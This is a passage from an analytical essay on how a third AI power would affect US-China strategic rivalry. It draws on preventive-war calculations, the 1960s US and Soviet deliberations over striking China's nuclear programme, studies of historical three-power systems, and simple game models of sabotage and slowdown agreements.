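Suppose a state has a p of 0.6 today and expects it to fall to 0.5 in three years. Its rival is equally likely to turn out harmless or dangerous, and the state's chance of surviving in peace is 0.8 if the rival is harmless and 0.2 if it is dangerous. If there are still two powers in three years, the state can attack a dangerous rival with a p of 0.5. Waiting is then worth the average of 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65. Attacking now is worth 0.6, so the state waits.

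Now suppose the state expects a neutral third power to appear within those three years and reduce q to 0.7. A later attack would give the state only a 0.35 chance of survival, so waiting is worth 0.575. The state therefore attacks now, even though nothing about its rival has changed.

The weakness in this reasoning is that the winner of a war today would still face the newcomer afterwards. If there were even a 5% chance that the newcomer would later destroy the weakened winner, attacking now would be worth 0.57, and the state would again prefer to wait. An early war makes sense only if the state expects to emerge strong enough to control the newcomer or stop its rise.

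The newcomer might also become an ally. In the example, if the alliance raised the state's chance of surviving in peace beside a dangerous rival from 0.2 to more than 0.4, waiting would again be the better choice. A government that wanted to become a third AI power could therefore make the transition safer by convincing both existing powers early on that it would help whichever of them was threatened, though it would be hard to convince both at once.

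### When the newcomer is the target

A state worried about the rise of a third power could attack the newcomer, which is likely to be much weaker than the state's main rival. The United States considered attacking China in the 1960s, when China was developing nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show that President Kennedy and his advisers did much more than talk about it.

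Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with the Soviet Union was to stop or delay a Chinese bomb. Soviet-Chinese relations were getting worse, so he hoped the Soviet government would help.

President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China's nuclear programme with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin would not discuss it. In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant military force, but before the trip a Pentagon official had prepared a paper listing joint steps that ended in American and Soviet air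 strikes.

Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that countries became more restrained once they had nuclear weapons, and that those without them shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson think that he may have cared more about repairing relations with China, and that he would have lost credibility with other communist governments if such talks had leaked. Bundy tried again in September 1964, and Dobrynin replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower.

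American officials also studied what they could do without Soviet help. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff advised in April 1963 that overt force was unrealistic. They thought that if the United States bombed the Chinese sites, Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in quickly or the conflict escalated. In September the government discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men so far into China without being shot down.

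Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the most careful study in April 1964. He thought an attack might miss sites that American intelligence had not found, and would delay the Chinese programme by only four or five years, because China would rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson had already concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, so he did not think the delay justified these risks.

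In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone on China's nuclear facilities, and he agreed. He was campaigning on a peace platform and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

American intelligence about China's nuclear programme was poor throughout. Analysts expected its first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. They wrongly believed a site at Baotou held a plutonium reactor, and thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule when in fact it had already produced the uranium for the bomb. The day before the test, CIA scientists estimated that it would probably happen within six to eight months. A government trying to strike before a third AI power emerged would face similar problems. Large data centres are easier to find than a bomb programme,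 but satellite photographs do not show how good a model is.

Five years later it was the Soviet Union that approached the United States. In March 1969 Chinese troops killed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the fighting continued for months. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Burr (2001) published the American record of the conversation in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*.

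The State Department called the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, saying that the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, thought that a limited war between the two communist powers would not be a disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. But the State Department's academic consultants warned that even a non-nuclear attack could destabilise Asia and Europe, and that the United States should avoid any appearance of colluding with the Soviet Union.

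On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that the Soviets had been asking foreign governments about a strike. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, argues that this made the threat credible to Chinese leaders, who had dismissed earlier Soviet warnings. Within weeks China agreed to negotiate, but its leaders still feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their small nuclear force on full alert, the only time China has done so. The reopening of the border talks that month ended the nuclear crisis, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

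It is unclear whether the Soviet Union ever intended to attack. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both. If the Soviets wanted to bring China to the negotiating table, they succeeded without a strike. They also had good reasons not to attack. State Department specialists thought an attack could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat. Gerson reports that China relied mainly on its huge army and the prospect of a long war to deter the Soviets, because it had little confidence in its few nuclear weapons.

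In both episodes, the superpower that wanted to stop China could not count on the other. This is a slightly different form of q, because the attacker had to worry about what the other superpower would do during and after the attack. China was also more useful to each superpower as a problem for the other. Kennedy had hoped to disarm China, but by 1969 Nixon wanted better relations with it because it could help balance Soviet power.

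Robert Johnson's point that an attack would only gain time also fits the calculation. Suppose a hostile newcomer will reduce a state's chance of survival, w, from 0.45 to 0.30, and a strike has a 50% chance of stopping it for good. Without escalation, the state's average chance of survival after the strike is 0.375. If escalation means destruction, the strike is worthwhile as long as the chance of escalation is below 20%. But if a successful strike only delays the newcomer and leaves w at 0.35 instead of 0.30, the chance of escalation must be below about 8%.

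Two cases are too few to show that newcomers are safe, and in both the target was a very large country with a strong army. An AI power with few soldiers would be easier to attack. An alliance might protect it instead, since China would risk war with the United States by striking a project in an allied country. The United States would be very unlikely to bomb an ally's data centres, but it could stop selling chips for them.

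### What earlier three-power systems were like

If Copeland is right, a state in a three-power system should need marked superiority to start a major war. Political scientists disagree about whether three-power systems are peaceful. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that they should be. If three states are about equally strong and one attacks another, the third will help the victim, because a victorious attacker would be twice its size. A state that foresees this will not attack.

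Randall Schweller is more pessimistic, because any two of the three powers can combine against the other, which, unlike an isolated state in a larger system, has no other potential ally. In the calculation, a state that is equal to its rival and has the third power's help might have a p of 0.8. Even if its partner later turns on it and q is 0.7, its chance of surviving through war is 0.56, so it attacks when w is 0.45. Without that help, its chance would be 0.35 and it would not attack. The restraint that Copeland expects from a third power therefore depends on whether that power's government chooses to help an attacker.

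Schweller's main case is the Second World War, in which he counts Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the poles from 1936. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland, and Germany invaded nine days later. This is a good example of two poles clearing the way for a war, but a poor test of Copeland's higher threshold, because Copeland says Germany had marked military superiority over each of its opponents. Motin doubts Schweller's count, noting that France was still among the strongest military powers in Schweller's own figures for 1940 and that the United States had not yet turned its industry into an army.

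Motin went further back for clearer cases. He looked for central wars, his term for intense wars that included most of the great powers and threatened the survival of at least one. This definition is a little broader than Copeland's, which requires a major war to involve all the great powers.

| System | Poles | Central wars | Who started them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt, the Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 4 | Seleucids three, Egypt one |
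| China's Three Kingdoms, AD 214–264 | Wei, Wu, Shu | 3 | One each |
| China's late Northern and Southern Dynasties, AD 535–577 | Eastern Wei (later Northern Qi), Western Wei (later Northern Zhou), Liang (later Chen) | 2 | Liang, Northern Zhou |

Three-power systems had nine wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. In an earlier study, Motin found one central war every 35 years in bipolar systems and every 39 years in multipolar ones. He therefore calls three-power systems the most warlike.

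His result on who attacks is even harder to reconcile with Copeland. The state ranked second at the time started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two and the weakest started none. A state in second place cannot have marked superiority over every other power. Some attackers were not declining either. Northern Zhou had been catching up with Northern Qi for years before conquering it in 577, and Wei destroyed Shu when it saw that Shu had worn itself out. Motin's explanation is that the second state hopes to replace the first and expects the third not to help the leader become even stronger.

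Nine wars is a small sample. If wars broke out at random about once every 37 years, there would be roughly a 5% chance of nine or more in 174 years, so luck is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The count also depends on where one war ends and the next begins. Motin admits that the whole Three Kingdoms period could count as a single conflict, which would leave seven wars. The chance of seven or more would be about 20%.

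A more serious problem with the comparison is that Motin's cases, chosen to differ in almost everything except the number of powers, also share a motive for war. The Mediterranean kings all wanted to restore Alexander the Great's empire, and the Chinese rulers all wanted to reunite China. States that each claim the right to rule the whole system have a strong reason to fight, however many of them there are. The United States and China are rivals, but neither claims to be the rightful government of the other.

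These cases weaken the idea that a third power reliably keeps the peace. The automatic rescue Wagner describes often did not happen. When Wei attacked Shu in 263, Wu launched diversionary attacks that did not help, then tried to seize some of Shu's territory before Wei could occupy it. Motin found the same rush to divide a collapsing power four times. This is bad for a declining state, because two neighbours that might carve it up would lower its w.

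Motin also found that the two weaker powers usually cooperated against the strongest. He illustrates why with an example from Schweller, in which three states have nine, six and three points of strength, and the winners of a war divide the loser's points in proportion to their own. If the smallest state helps the strongest defeat the middle one, it ends up with 4.5 points to its partner's 13.5. It does better by helping the middle state defeat the strongest, which leaves it with 6 points to its partner's 12.

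By Motin's rule, a third AI power weaker than both leaders should lean towards China, the weaker of the two, but the most likely candidates are American partners. The rule depends only on strength, while governments also care about geography, trade, and which state they trust. A French or Japanese government is unlikely to feel safer with a stronger China just because America is ahead. Repeated American threats to cut off their access to chips or models could change that.

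### A third power with advanced AI and a weak army

The first strong rival to the American and Chinese AI industries might be a state or group of states with little military power. It could not threaten the winner of a war, so q would stay at 1. It could still affect w by sharing its technology, or selling it to the other side. The table compares the attack thresholds for the two kinds of newcomer, using the same values of w as before.

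| Third power's attitude to the declining state | Strong in AI and arms | Strong in AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Allied | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hostile | 0.43 | 0.30 |

A neutral AI power without an army does nothing to prevent an attack. One allied with the declining state preserves peace as well as a fully armed ally would, because the alliance improves that state's prospects. A hostile one is the worst of the six cases, because it makes waiting more dangerous without threatening the winner. The declining state would then attack even with only a one-in-three chance of victory.

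The likely candidates for a third AI power are close to the United States, so the effect of a new power depends on which state is declining. If the United States is declining, a new AI power among its allies would make it more secure and raise its threshold to 0.60. If China is declining, it would see the same newcomer as adding to American strength, which could lower China's threshold to 0.30. Beijing might see middle powers as aligned with Washington even if they build advanced AI to become independent of it.

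A third power could reduce this danger by making its technology available to both sides. An open-weight model close to the frontier would be useful to both China and the United States, and would make either country less likely to fall hopelessly behind. It would also give the same capabilities to criminals and to governments that neither country trusts. Selling access to a model that runs on the third power's own servers would be safer, but a Chinese buyer would have to worry about being cut off in a crisis.

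A weak army also makes the newcomer a tempting target. In 1969 China could threaten the Soviet Union with a war lasting years, but a small country with excellent AI models could not make that threat.

The distinction might not last, because a state with excellent AI and enough money could build drones, missiles and cyber weapons faster than it could train a large conventional army. Its effect on q would then grow, perhaps within a few years. Until then, the state would be in the dangerous position described earlier, strong enough to worry the existing powers but too weak to deter them.

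### Sabotage and agreements with three players

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal relies on each state being able to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate AI. A third power would seem to strengthen this threat. If each of two rivals has an independent 50% chance of disabling the leader's project, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds.

But each rival might prefer to let the other take the risk. Suppose that stopping the leader is worth 2 points to each rival, and that a rival who carries out the sabotage loses 1 point to retaliation. A single rival would always act. With two, in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each holds back half the time, so nobody acts in a quarter of cases. Waltz saw the same problem in systems with several great powers.

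Sabotage could also help the third power. If two states disabled each other's data centres, they would still have their armies but would fall behind the state that stayed out in AI. Mueller compares sabotage to chess, in which a losing player gladly exchanges a rook for a queen, but the comparison works less well with a third player who has kept all the pieces. An advanced third AI power could therefore discourage sabotage as an armed neutral discourages war, even if it had no army.

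This restraint would be weaker if the attacker thought it could hide. When there are only two AI powers, the victim of a serious cyberattack will usually suspect the other one. A third power gives the victim a second suspect, so it might retaliate against the wrong one. The third power could exploit this to start a conflict between the other two. Burr and Richelson report that in 1965 the US Navy suggested China might fire missiles at the United States from a submarine in a way that made the Soviet Union look responsible. The fear was premature, because China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. AI agents that break into foreign computers could cause the same confusion much more cheaply, whether or not anyone intended it.

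A third power would also make agreements to slow down harder to reach. In Katzke and Futerman's game for two countries, each should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing so. The game can be extended to three countries by assuming that a country that holds back gets 10 points if the other two also hold back and nothing otherwise, while a country that races gets 2 points if it races alone and 1 if it does not. If the other two decide independently, each country should hold back only if it thinks each of the others has more than a one-in-three chance of doing so.

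The US-China dialogue on AI has only two governments to satisfy, which is an advantage while nobody else can build frontier models. If a third power could build them, a limit on the United States and China alone would give it a chance to overtake both, so they would have to bring it into the talks before the limit took effect. The test-ban talks of 1963 had this problem. Burr and Richelson report that Khrushchev would not agree to isolate China as long as France refused to accept the ban. Motin writes that American officials now want China to join nuclear agreements that used to involve only Washington and Moscow.
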